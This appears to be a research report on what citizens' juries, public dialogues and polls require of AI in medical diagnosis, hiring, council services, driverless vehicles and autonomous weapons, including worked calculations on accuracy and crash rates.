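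The study was a simulation and did not measure patient outcomes, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. But in April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston published a similar result from a real-world test, in which an AI model diagnosed patients better than doctors did, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

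#### Error

A doctor who is less accurate than the system can still improve its results by catching some of its mistakes. The doctor can also make things worse by overruling it when it is right. Let *g* be the share of the system's wrong diagnoses that the doctor corrects, and *f* the share of its right diagnoses that the doctor overturns. On the journal cases:

accuracy with a doctor in charge = 83% × (1 − *f*) + 17% × *g*

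If the doctor corrects 36% of the system's errors, which was the success rate of doctors with reference materials across all the cases, accuracy rises by about 6 percentage points. That gain disappears if the doctor also overturns more than about 7% of the system's correct diagnoses. The 36% figure is probably too high, since the cases the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for the doctor too. For the emergency cases, the same calculation with a 47% success rate lets the doctor overturn up to about 12% of correct diagnoses.

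So the premise about error isn't true in general. Whether it holds has to be measured for each system and each kind of case, and the answer can change. If doctors lose practice, as the Australian jurors feared, *g* will fall. If they approve whatever the system proposes, both *f* and *g* are zero and the check only adds delay.

There are still reasons to involve a doctor. The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, but a patient would accept several wrong diagnoses of a minor rash to avoid one missed heart attack. A doctor who intervenes only when a mistake could be fatal might therefore be worth having even if overall accuracy fell slightly. Doctors may also notice failures that have little to do with medical reasoning, such as a blood result filed under the wrong name.

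#### Responsibility

Even a more accurate system needs someone to answer for its mistakes. At 83% accuracy, the system is wrong about 17 in every 100 patients, and each of them may want an explanation or compensation. The Medical Council of Ireland, which regulates doctors, says the treating clinician should remain responsible whenever AI plays a role, according to RDJ LLP's *AI in medicine the medical council publishes its position statement*.

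That puts clinicians in a difficult position when the system diagnoses better than they do. They will have to explain themselves if they overrule it and turn out to be wrong, but if they defer to it, they must answer for a judgment they could not have reached alone. In Law Society Gazette's *Liability 'gap' in AI health guidance*, Sarah Townley of MPS, which supports medical professionals, says that clinicians already face new legal challenges over consent, accountability and clinical judgement.

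Someone still needs to be accountable, but not necessarily a clinician who checks every result. A hospital could accept liability for the systems it buys, or a manufacturer for the ones it sells. The Irish jury's regulator, which could impose penalties, and the Australian jury's mandatory reporting would both help hold those organisations to account.

#### Knowledge of the patient

Doctors do not always have a better grasp of the facts than AI, because a busy team can easily miss one line in a long record. Michigan Public describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working, but the AI had scanned the records and correctly flagged a history of lupus, which can inflame the heart, as the likely cause.

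However, the Microsoft cases favour the system in this respect because they were already written up. Someone had turned a frightened or confused person's complaints into text and decided which details to include. Real patients forget symptoms and understate how much they drink. Microsoft's planned work with Beth Israel Deaconess will involve actual patients, so it should provide better evidence of whether the system keeps its advantage on a ward.

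Treatment also depends on what the patient wants. An 85-year-old correctly diagnosed with cancer might prefer chemotherapy or a few quieter months at home. The Australian jury recommended that care respect each patient's values and beliefs, and that point holds however accurate diagnosis becomes. But it supports letting the patient make the final decision with a clinician's help, so it's a poor argument for having a clinician approve a diagnosis.

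#### Human contact

The Microsoft result does not change the need for human contact. Someone who has just learned that they have a serious illness may want a person in the room, regardless of how the hospital reached the diagnosis.

But human contact is different from human control. Patients rarely meet the radiologist who reads their scan, so requiring a radiologist to check it would add little human contact. A nurse who sits down with a patient to explain a result provides that contact even if a machine produced the result alone. Automation could increase contact if hospitals let staff spend the saved time with patients, as some of the Australian jurors hoped, or reduce it if hospitals used the savings to employ fewer people.

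Participants in Frost and colleagues' groups wanted to keep both contact with clinicians and the clinicians' authority. Some people may think that a human should make decisions about their body, even if those decisions are somewhat less accurate. This would be a fifth premise, and "never replacing them" may partly express it. Better test scores for AI could not refute it, though they could show how much accuracy would be lost by following it.

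### The question juries have yet to face

Neither jury could consider the Microsoft result, since the Australian one finished in April 2023 and the Irish one in December 2024. The Australian performance standard would allow a system like MAI-DxO to qualify for approval if it did as well on real patients, subject to the jury's other conditions, but the Irish principle would still rule out letting it replace a doctor. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two British juries in 2019 that preferred accuracy to explanation in scenarios about stroke and kidney transplants. A doctor can check a diagnosis that comes without an explanation, so those jurors weren't agreeing to do without the doctor.

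Organisers of a future jury could tell jurors that an AI system diagnoses 83 of 100 patients correctly when working alone and 80 when a doctor makes the final decision, then ask which arrangement they prefer. Jurors who choose the system alone wanted the doctor mainly as protection against mistakes. Those who keep the doctor are willing to accept three more wrong diagnoses per 100 patients, and the organisers could ask whether they would accept ten.

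## What do people require of AI that decides about jobs, housing and public services?

People want an explanation more when AI screens job applicants than when it diagnoses a stroke, even though a wrong diagnosis can be fatal. An applicant can use the reasons to challenge a rejection or do better next time, while a stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment quickly. In council services, many people want a person to make the final decisions about residents' lives but would let AI send a crew to fix a pothole. It is harder to tell whether people would reject some uses regardless of the safeguards, because organisers have rarely given them that option.

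### Accuracy against explanation

The two British juries that preferred accuracy to explanation for strokes and kidney transplants also considered two cases outside medicine, where most jurors chose differently. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, commissioned the juries jointly with a patient safety research centre in Manchester, according to its *Project explAIn* (2019). The ICO wanted evidence for guidance on explaining AI decisions, which the government had asked it to write with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

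The two juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each had 18 members and met for five days in February 2019. Most jurors had answered an advert on a job website, and each juror received £500. The organisers balanced the juries by age, gender, ethnicity and education, and tried to match jurors' views on automation to those in a national survey. Ten of the 36 jurors (28%) were comfortable with fully automated decisions, compared with 26% in the survey.

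The votes come from *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, by van der Veer and colleagues, in which jurors chose between three imaginary systems for each case. The least accurate was right 75% of the time and could show its full reasoning. Another was right 85% of the time, about as often as a human expert, and showed which factors mattered but not how. The most accurate was right 95% of the time and gave almost no explanation. The last column shows how far the average accuracy of the jurors' choices fell below 95%.

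| Case | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation | Average accuracy given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 1.4 points |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 | 1.1 points |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 | 9.4 points |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 | 11.9 points |

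In the criminal justice case, 15 jurors preferred a system that would be wrong about 25 offenders in every 100 to one that would be wrong about five.

The juries in the two cities voted similarly except on hiring. The Manchester jury split evenly, with six votes for each system, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle one, although both juries had received the same materials and heard the same witnesses. A study with only one jury would have found either no settled public view on hiring or a clear preference for compromise, depending on the city.

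### Why the answer changed with the setting

Jurors' comments suggest that, in these votes, they were thinking about what someone could do with an explanation. The size of the stakes cannot explain the votes, since jurors cared least about explanations in the two cases where a patient could die. A stroke patient cannot use an explanation to change the scan, and one juror compared a kidney match to a lottery, where the winner needs to know that they won but not the order in which the balls came up. A rejected job applicant, however, could find out which requirement they had missed and work on it, or show that the employer had rejected them for a bad reason. Jurors thought an offender could also use an explanation to learn what to change.

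Jurors also questioned what "accurate" meant outside medicine. A patient has either had a stroke or not, but jurors didn't think there was necessarily one best person for a job. One doubted that AI could detect anything as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend, and another thought accuracy mattered less in the criminal justice case because the data were so subjective. If a police force has treated some groups unfairly, a system trained on its records could score 95% by repeating those unfair decisions. Some jurors who appeared to give up 20 points of accuracy may not have believed that the extra accuracy was real.

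Most jurors also compared AI with what people do now. Only one thought AI decisions should come with an explanation where a human decision-maker wouldn't normally give one, and none wanted explanations in every context. The ICO put the findings to three groups of data scientists, executives, lawyers and data protection staff, who generally considered the jurors' demands modest and achievable. Some wanted to hold AI to a higher standard than people, because people often give explanations that suit themselves and do not describe how they really decided. Others warned that a very detailed explanation could help people game the system, for example by adding words to their CVs that the system scores highly.

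Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison between settings is weakened by differences in the witnesses jurors heard. The witnesses for the medical cases included a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from a stroke charity. Those for the other two settings were recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them. Hearing from a rejected job applicant might have led more jurors to favour explanation. The trade-off between accuracy and explanation is also partly artificial, because a simple model that people can follow is sometimes as accurate as a complex one.

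Jurors also could not vote to leave the decision to a person. The nine who chose the unexplained system for hiring may have preferred it to the other two without wanting any, so their votes don't show that they would accept any of them.

### The right to contest a decision

A jury in 2018 considered under what conditions, if any, it is appropriate to use automated decision systems. The Royal Society for Arts (RSA), a British charity, ran it over four days with 25 to 29 people and funding from the AI company DeepMind. According to the RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology*, jurors wanted independent outside audits, a legal requirement to explain decisions and a right to appeal. They thought the duty to explain should be stronger when the outcome might be bad for the person, such as being turned down for a promotion.

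Jurors were open to letting a system decide their pay rises and promotions because they would welcome an unbiased assessment. For hiring, they wanted an external body to set and enforce rules for employers, according to the RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI*. For police stop-and-search decisions, they also wanted human oversight.

An ordinary poll that accompanied the jury found much more negative views. In April 2018, 60% of 2,074 British adults opposed automated decisions in recruitment and criminal justice, and only 14% knew that employers used such systems. The results might differ because the jurors had more information, because they could attach conditions, or because the jury was small.

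Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI split the right to contest a decision into separate steps. Organisations using such a system had to tell people before it made an important decision about them, and explain the system's purpose and the nature of the decision, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). They also had to adopt a risk management policy and assess the system's impact. After an adverse decision, the person would get a statement of reasons, a chance to correct the data and an appeal to a human reviewer "if feasible", according to a brief by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank.

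Suppose a landlord's screening system rejects a woman because it has confused her with someone of the same name who was once evicted. The statement of reasons tells her that an eviction counted against her, so she knows what to correct. After she gets the record corrected, she appeals and a person reconsiders her application. Otherwise, the correction might help only with the next flat. She could find the mistake without following the system's whole reasoning, for example with the middle system in the 2019 juries, which showed only what mattered. If the landlord ignored her, she couldn't sue under the law, which left enforcement to the state's attorney general.

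The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's October 2025 deliberative poll was about the proposals in this law, which Colorado replaced in 2026. It included a national sample of 202 people and a Colorado sample of 52, which had its own control group of 67. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, along with consumer rights and the legal responsibilities of the organisations that develop and use it. The lab's public summary gives the design but no results, so it doesn't show whether support for notice, appeals or human review rose after people heard the arguments. The Colorado sample could show only large differences from the rest of the country, since its margin of error would be about 14 points even if the organisers had drawn it at random.

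Being given reasons and a chance to correct errors doesn't help everyone. A system might reject a job applicant for a two-year gap in her CV, when she spent those years looking after her dying father. The gap is real and the system applied its rule correctly, so she has nothing to correct and needs someone who can make an exception. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) calls this "negotiability", the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around the system. The study drew on five workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US, who saw AI as good at mechanical tasks but largely incapable of morally complex judgments. Their view of AI as a rigid rule-follower is dated, since a current language model could read the applicant's explanation and take it into account. But the employer would still have to let the model, or whoever hears the appeal, depart from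 the rule. A human reviewer who can only check that the computer applied the criteria correctly would reject her again.

### When someone has to lose

An appeal is most useful when the organisation can correct a mistake without hurting anyone else. That isn't possible during a brownout, when electricity is short and restoring one household's supply means cutting another's. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a citizens' jury in Brussels on an imaginary AI system that would share out electricity during a brownout.

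The organisers picked 20 people from 100 volunteers, but only 14 came to the first of the three eight-hour sessions, 12 to the second and nine to the last. Nine people are too few to represent a city, and those who stayed may have been the most interested in the subject.

They ended with seven principles. The system must:

- guarantee everyone's primary needs;
- redistribute in favour of disadvantaged people;
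- not cut anyone's supply without validating the situation;
- exclude certain discriminatory data;
- collect as little data as it can while still working properly;
- give access to its algorithms, in common language, so that people can audit them;
- take users' objections into account.

These two principles are fairly compatible in a mild shortage. Suppose 100 households each need one unit of electricity for essentials such as a fridge and a light. With 150 units, the system can cover everyone's essentials and give disadvantaged households priority for the other 50. With 80 units, 20 households must go without essentials whatever the system does, so it can't satisfy the first principle. The second doesn't settle whether a poor family with a baby should come before a wealthy man who depends on a dialysis machine at home.

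The system would also need to collect highly sensitive data to identify and favour people who are poor or ill. The principles on privacy and discrimination weigh against collecting it. A designer could satisfy all three principles only by deciding which facts about a household are necessary, and the jurors had not settled that.

Winning an appeal after two days would not help the man on dialysis if the brownout lasted four hours. He would need to register his machine and contest his place in the queue before any shortage began. The rule against cutting supply without validation could also protect him if it means that someone checks with the household first, but it doesn't specify who would check or whether it has to be a person.

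In one exercise, jurors had to choose which of two fictional types of household should get electricity, working from very short descriptions. They appealed to solidarity, vulnerability and equity, and the discussion became emotional. Pop Stefanija and Heyman inferred that some ethical dilemmas might be too complex for AI systems to resolve.

The jury had no chance to reach that conclusion, because the organisers had told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should do the job at all. One juror complained afterwards that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". Without AI, a grid operator could cut power to each district for an hour in turn, which would spread the loss and require no data about anyone's health or income. Jurors needed a comparison with an option like this to judge whether the AI system was worth having. The system also had no dataset or working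 model, so the organisers could not answer detailed questions about how it would decide. The two expert witnesses were a computer scientist and a legal scholar, and nobody spoke for the local groups that already share energy.

### Potholes, school places and council homes

In a public dialogue, Cambridgeshire residents considered decisions with a wider range of stakes. ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, commissioned the dialogue, and the research agency Hopkins Van Mil ran it. In November 2025, 95 residents spent five days on an online platform responding to fictional examples of AI in council services, and 29 of them then met for a workshop.

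ai@cam's *Public dialogue on AI in local government* reports that many participants started from the view that AI should never make a final decision. After more discussion, some groups narrowed this to decisions about people or things that directly affect their lives, such as appeals against school exclusion, and especially those involving vulnerable children and adults. They were particularly uneasy about financial matters, but they could imagine AI grading a pothole and deciding to send a team out. On the ladder of autonomy, they would let AI act by itself on roads (step three or four) but only make proposals about people (step two).

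Participants did not apply the distinction very strictly. Their list of jobs that AI could usefully do for a council included allocating school places and processing applications for disabled parking permits, both of which directly affect people's lives. They may have assumed that staff would check the results. Or perhaps they meant the rule to cover decisions that call for judgment, and thought these tasks only required applying fixed criteria.

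Participants disagreed about using AI for prediction, such as identifying families who might need social care, even when a person would decide how to respond. Some saw a chance to help early, but others feared a self-fulfilling prophecy. If social workers visit a family because a computer has flagged it, they will look harder for problems and probably find more, which then seems to confirm the prediction. Having a person make the final decision offers little protection if the prediction has already influenced the evidence.

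The dialogue resumed in May 2026 with 26 people, 23 from the workshop and three from the online group. The organisers added those three to include more people from poorer backgrounds, particularly those with experience of social housing. This time the participants met the researchers behind six real projects that ai@cam had chosen to fund. ai@cam therefore had an interest in a favourable response, but its *AI in Local Government* (2026) records plenty of criticism.

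Participants were most comfortable with tools that handle documents. One reads the maps that people submit with planning applications, a job staff currently do by hand. "This is a data project and not a human project," one participant said. Some still worried that it would eliminate entry-level jobs, or that officers would lose the skill to spot its mistakes. They were reassured that officers remain responsible for the output, and that the tool uses little energy and is less likely than a chatbot to make things up. Many had assumed that all AI was like ChatGPT.

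The housing projects met more resistance. One project would predict which council homes are likely to need repairs, so that the council can act before the damage gets worse. Several participants replied that councils already knew about problems and did nothing. "We're capable of raising problems ourselves, and we do, but then nothing happens," one said. Better oversight of the AI would not answer this objection, because these participants wanted enough money and staff to do the repairs.

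Another project would analyse almost ten years of records from Camden, in London, to show social housing applicants which homes they have a realistic chance of getting. Participants hoped it would make the process clearer, but some pointed out that it would add no homes and might give people false hope. They also saw a flaw in the records, because if applicants lose out for rejecting an offer, some will accept an unsuitable home, and a system trained on their choices could learn that such homes suit people like them. An individual right to appeal would do little about this, because each decision could look reasonable on its own. Finding the problem requires examining the pattern across thousands of cases, which the auditors that the 2018 jurors asked for could do.

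In both phases, participants wanted a named person to be responsible for each use of AI, so that nobody could blame the technology for a mistake. They also asked for accessible ways to challenge decisions. A named person does not replace a right to appeal, because an officer who answers for a system that makes 10,000 decisions a year can fix a recurring fault or switch the system off, but can't reconsider every case.

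### What people refuse

The Cambridgeshire dialogue is the best evidence on whether people would rule out AI entirely, because organisers asked participants where it should never be used. Some said whole areas, including housing, social services, legal matters, health and benefits, were too complex and consequential for AI. Most thought AI could have a role in any council service if it met their principles.

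Participants also said councils should never use AI without residents' knowledge and consent, or on data from people who had not consented. These limits are conditions, since the use becomes acceptable once people agree to it. Participants' objections to surveillance, and to AI in services that need compassion, come closer to refusing a use whatever the safeguards. More thorough testing or more opportunities to appeal would not make a system any less a form of surveillance.

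Even the objection to surveillance weakened when participants considered a use that many of them liked. One of the six projects uses cameras on bin lorries to spot illegally dumped rubbish, with software that blurs faces and number plates. Many participants were enthusiastic and suggested using the footage to report other problems, including illegally parked cars, although a council that wanted to fine the drivers would need the number plates that the software blurs. Others objected that the cameras would film people without their consent, including women who had fled domestic violence. If the council applied the rule on consent literally, it could not run the cameras, because it could not ask everyone the lorries pass.

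ai@cam's *The next phase of the AI conversation* (2026) presents the dialogue as a sign that people no longer ask whether local government should use AI, only where it is the right tool. That is a fair account of the general mood, but for particular projects the second question often led back to the first. Participants asked why social housing applicants needed AI when a website with search filters might do, and why refuse collectors couldn't report dumped rubbish themselves. No safeguard answers this kind of objection. The council has to show that the AI does something worthwhile that a simpler method can't.

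One participant wanted the option to say "I don't want any part of it". A council can offer that to someone who dislikes chatbots by keeping staff on the phones. Opting out is much harder to offer when AI ranks homes for repair, because a tenant who opts out still needs a place in the queue. The council has to decide how urgent her leaking roof is compared with the homes the system has scored.

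## What do people require of driverless vehicles and autonomous weapons?

People who have discussed driverless vehicles at length mostly accept them if someone other than the manufacturer checks that they are safe, responsibility after a crash is clear, poorer and disabled people can use the services, and there is a human to fall back on. Requiring approval before the AI acts, as people often do with AI agents, doesn't work on the road because a passenger can't approve every turn. The best-known evidence on weapons that select their own targets comes from opinion polls, in which most people oppose them.

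### A day of debate in each city

In 2018 and 2019, Missions Publiques, a French organisation that runs public debates, held discussions on driverless vehicles in Europe, North America and Asia. Its *Citizens’ debate on driverless vehicles* describes the 2019 events, which lasted a day and covered about fifty questions, including job losses, personal data and disabled people's mobility. Participants watched information videos instead of hearing from experts, which the organisers suggest let them talk without fear of being judged. However, this meant they could not question experts as a citizens' jury questions witnesses. The project's partners included Airbus, the insurer Allianz and the public transport operator Keolis, all of which could gain or lose from driverless vehicles.

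*Engaging citizens in driverless mobility* (Chng, Kong and colleagues, 2021) analysed the views of 945 participants in 15 cities. People in every city were optimistic, preferred driverless public transport to other uses, and trusted national governments most to lead its introduction. But they trusted the vehicles less as the level of automation rose. Chng and colleagues suspect this was partly because automation was presented as a series of steps, which makes the last step look the hardest and most dangerous. Participants may also have wanted a person who could take over. That isn't always safer, because the car may have to hand control back to a driver who has stopped paying attention.

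*What do people want?* (Missions Publiques, 2019) reports that participants in Lille worried about the cost of driverless vehicles. One asked, "Will it be only for the richest?" Participants wanted everyone to have access to the same service, and the metropolitan authority to lead the transition. *To embrace or not to embrace?* (Chng, Anowar and Cheah, 2021) reports that people in a survey and citizen debate in Singapore wanted clearer rules on liability, rigorous tests, and for the authorities to test the vehicles on the roads before the public could use them.

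### Workshops with a ride

The UK Department for Transport's *The Great Self-Driving Exploration* (2023) reports on its 2022 workshops, where people could ride in self-driving vehicles as well as discuss them. The workshops took place in Manchester, Taunton and Alnwick, a rural town in Northumberland. The 177 main participants met for three full days over three weeks. Another 64 people, from groups that included teenagers, over-65s and disabled people, attended half-day workshops. Participants tried a six-passenger shuttle and a two-passenger pod in trials run with Aurrigo, which makes self-driving vehicles.

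Participants answered surveys before and after the programme. The share who said they knew "a fair amount" about self-driving vehicles rose from 11% to 68%, and the share who said "a great deal" rose from zero to 14%. They also became more comfortable with using the vehicles and sharing the road with them, and the ride increased their comfort more than information alone did. Women were less comfortable than men at first, but about equally comfortable after the rides.

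The participants were initially more optimistic about technology than the other groups surveyed, so the wider public might have responded less warmly. Polls of local residents who had neither attended the workshops nor taken a ride also showed more positive views after the trial, which suggests that the workshops did not cause all of the change. The rides were a limited test because they followed set routes with safety operators on board. Some participants experienced emergency stops and software glitches, which could entrench negative views.

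The most persuasive information was the high proportion of collisions involving human error, which the department puts at 88% of recorded collisions in Great Britain in 2020. That leaves a lot of room for improvement, but it's unclear how much of it driverless cars would achieve, because a car that never gets drunk might still make mistakes that no human driver would.

By the end, participants had settled on fairly detailed conditions:

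- extensive testing, including with disabled passengers;
- a gradual introduction, with a choice about whether to use the vehicles;
- fares no higher than those on existing public transport;
- new laws on liability and safety, covering people outside the vehicle too;
- human backup for the technology.

Participants were still most likely to consider a private self-driving vehicle if they shared the driving with it, although interest in driverless public transport grew the most. In Manchester, they doubted that the technology would add much beyond what better ordinary services, such as later buses, could provide.

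### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally before authorising it. For this decision, the transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles, designed to secure two results:

1. Authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.
2. Roads in Great Britain will be safer with these vehicles than without them.

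If cheap driverless taxis drew enough passengers away from trains, which are much safer than cars, injuries could rise even if every taxi drove carefully.

The public had little part in choosing the safety standard for driverless vehicles. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) traces the standard to a 2022 report by the law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland. They proposed three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers, but they disagreed on how much safer, so the law reform bodies left the decision to ministers. The government then proposed the competent and careful driver standard, which 56% of respondents to its consultation supported and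 39% opposed.

In 2025, after Parliament had put the standard into law, the department asked for evidence on how to apply it. Of the 80 responses, 65 came from organisations, none of them a disability group, according to the summary of responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026). Some respondents thought the standard was too low for machines that see in every direction and never tire. Others thought it was a reasonable balance between safety and getting the benefits sooner.

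The Department for Transport commissioned six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and the Norfolk village of Acle, separating drivers from non-drivers. *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that 37.9% considered the careful and competent driver a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles before the workshops, and 72.6% did afterwards. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure, whose share fell from 44.8% to 16.7%.

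Many participants at first found the phrase "careful and competent" driver vague, and some took it to mean an average driver, which most participants rejected as a standard. Support grew after the organisers showed a graph of driving quality that placed the careful and competent driver well above average, as a "golden standard". Some participants wanted the top 5% of drivers or a driving instructor as the benchmark, and participants responded well to a suggestion of the advanced driving test. A few rural non-drivers still thought that driverless vehicles should not be compared with human drivers at all.

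The draft principles appear less demanding than what these participants had in mind. They come closest to defining the comparison in a principle on data, which refers to British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Many ordinary drivers fit that description at least some of the time. The workshop researchers recommended criteria that make clear the standard is "the very best drivers", but the department chose careful and competent drivers instead. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard and that setting one could delay the vehicles and their safety benefits. It also wanted to match a planned international regulation.

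Participants had more influence on the form of the principles. Like most respondents to the call for evidence, they described good driving in terms of behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and leaving space for cyclists. The department based its ten draft principles largely on such behaviours. Under them, vehicles should follow traffic law, respond to hazards early, behave predictably, interact safely with emergency services and stay within the conditions they were designed for. They should also improve safety for all road users without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group.

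The rules people want driverless vehicles to follow can conflict. In another British project on the ethics of these vehicles, workshop participants strongly suggested that the vehicles must always obey the rules of the road, according to the Rees Jeffreys Road Fund, which paid for the project. But survey respondents who had to choose between breaking a rule and causing an injury wanted the vehicle to minimise harm. The draft includes both compliance and harm reduction but does not rank them.

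The consultation on the draft ran until 9 September 2026, and the government plans to ask Parliament to approve the statement in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the trade association for British insurance brokers. The department expects the wider regulations to be in place in the second half of that year.

### How safe is safe enough?

People often say what they require of driverless vehicles without knowing how dangerous the roads are now. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that 92% of respondents to a UK survey underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured in 2023, and that the average guess was less than half the official figure. Workshop participants still disagreed once they knew the figures. Those who thought most people drove well found the casualties proportionate to the amount of driving, while those who thought otherwise found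 them high.

One workshop participant and one respondent to the call for evidence suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected the idea for now, partly because British fleets will be too small to produce enough data. Suppose that careful drivers cause one serious crash every 10 million miles. Even a fleet that was only as safe as they are would have about a 5% chance of driving 30 million miles without one:

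chance of no serious crash = e^(−30/10) ≈ 5%

So a fleet would need roughly 30 million crash-free miles to provide good evidence that it was safer. *London is the big test for driverless cars* (Wolmar, 2026) reports that a couple of dozen vehicles were being tested in London with safety drivers in October 2026. If 24 vehicles each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would need 25 years to cover that distance.

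Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo's analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, nearly five times the 56.7 million miles in the Waymo study that the British consultation paper cites.

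Waymo's human comparison isn't limited to careful and competent drivers, but its margin is probably large enough to beat them as well. Suppose that drunk or distracted people drive 10% of all miles and crash five times as often as everyone else. If attentive drivers have one crash per million miles, the average is 1.4:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

A car with 82% fewer crashes than average would crash about 0.25 times per million miles, a quarter of the attentive drivers' rate. For the car to be only as safe as attentive drivers, drunk and distracted drivers would have to crash about 47 times as often as everyone else. This calculation can't show whether Waymo is safer than the top 5% of drivers, because nobody has measured those drivers' crash rate here.

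On the evidence from American streets, Waymo's cars easily meet the demand to be safer than an average driver. The same may not be true of other companies' vehicles or on British roads. Rural participants in the workshops wanted evidence about single-track lanes, farm machinery and horses, and some asked for trials in their own area.

### What a good average leaves open

The first condition that the record does not settle is independent proof of safety. After the workshops, 35 of the 84 participants said they would most trust independent certification or audits as evidence of safety, while 16 chose real-world figures on collisions and injuries. Participants generally considered information from private companies unreliable, and Waymo produced the 82% figure itself. An outside body could meet this condition by checking the data behind it.

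An average can also miss dangerous behaviour that happens to injure no one. According to Fortune, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so the incidents would not add to its count of injury crashes. But they go against the draft British principles on obeying temporary restrictions and responding to emergency services. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, although its cars kept running on city streets.

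Several cars made a similar mistake, which matters because cars that run the same software may all be confused by the same layout, a risk that some respondents to the British call for evidence had raised. Human drivers differ, so one driver's confusion about roadworks is little evidence that the next will be confused. A fleet of driverless cars can have a very good average safety record and still fail repeatedly in one kind of situation. Regulators can limit the damage by restricting where the cars may drive until the company fixes the fault, as California did.

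Average safety may also improve while one group of road users becomes less safe. Suppose that a city has 100 road injuries a year, 80 to people in cars and 20 to cyclists. If driverless cars cut injuries to people in cars to 10 but raised injuries to cyclists to 25, the total would still fall by 65%. Waymo's earlier figures, quoted in the consultation paper, suggest that this hasn't happened with its fleet. They show reductions of 92% in crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% for both cyclists and motorcyclists. Regulators would still need to check each group separately, and the draft principle on disproportionate risk gives them a reason to do so.

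Drivers in the Leicester workshop wanted industry and the government to explain what happens after an accident, both for passengers and for other road users. A safety record cannot settle who is responsible. The British framework makes a regulated body responsible for keeping each vehicle up to the required standard, and a licensed operator generally responsible for problems during journeys with no human in charge. This identifies an organisation to pursue, but an injured cyclist would also need to know how to claim compensation and how soon it would arrive.

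Human backup is difficult to provide because drivers do more than operate the vehicle. Government research identified 66 roles that drivers perform and found 21 of them difficult to fulfil without a driver or attendant on board, according to the Department for Transport's summary of responses. The summary also mentions a report from the United States of two men who stopped a driverless vehicle and harassed the woman inside for several minutes. A remote operator could have called the police but not physically intervened. The draft principles do not cover managing risks to passengers, which the department intends to address in other parts of the rules.

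Access and cost depend even less on how well the cars drive. A very safe taxi is no use to someone who can't afford it or can't get a wheelchair into it. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) includes accessibility, congestion and passenger safety among its criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services and considers job losses among taxi drivers. Local authorities can deal with most of these issues better than a vehicle safety test can, but Wolmar points out that central government is setting the timetable for London.

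Even people who accept the statistics may judge driverless cars by single crashes. *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into...* (O'Malley, 2026) reports that after a Waymo taxi and a motorbike collided in south London in June 2026, many people online took a photograph of the aftermath as proof that the technology was dangerous. The workshop participants were also strict about the road incidents that organisers described to them, and usually thought a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash. But one non-driver in Leicester argued that automated cars deserve some of the leniency people give human drivers, since nobody would ban everyone from driving after one accident. A standard that permits no crashes would keep driverless cars off the road even if they saved many lives.

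### Weapons that choose their own targets

Opinion polls and meetings of government experts are the most prominent sources of evidence on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding. In *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Ipsos (2021) found that 62% of respondents in 28 countries opposed using these weapons in war and 21% supported it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants to ban them, commissioned the poll.

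Opponents of autonomous weapons could choose more than one reason. About two-thirds said that machines should not be allowed to kill, and about half said that the weapons would be unaccountable. Making a named commander answer for every attack might satisfy people who gave only the second reason, but neither that nor better accuracy would satisfy those who object to machines killing at all.

Some of the opposition depends on the circumstances, though. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) reports two survey experiments in which Americans were more supportive of developing autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them to protect American forces. Under the Martens clause, a principle of the laws of war that dates from 1899, "the dictates of public conscience" protect people where no treaty does. Campaigners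 cite polls as evidence of this public conscience, but polls are weak support for a general ban when the answers change with the scenario.

A mini-public could examine the scenarios one at a time. Members might accept a ship's defences firing at incoming missiles, which leave no time for human approval, and still reject a drone that hunts individual people. They could also consider how much difference human approval makes. An officer with ten seconds to confirm each target is formally in charge (step two on the ladder of autonomy) but can't check much.

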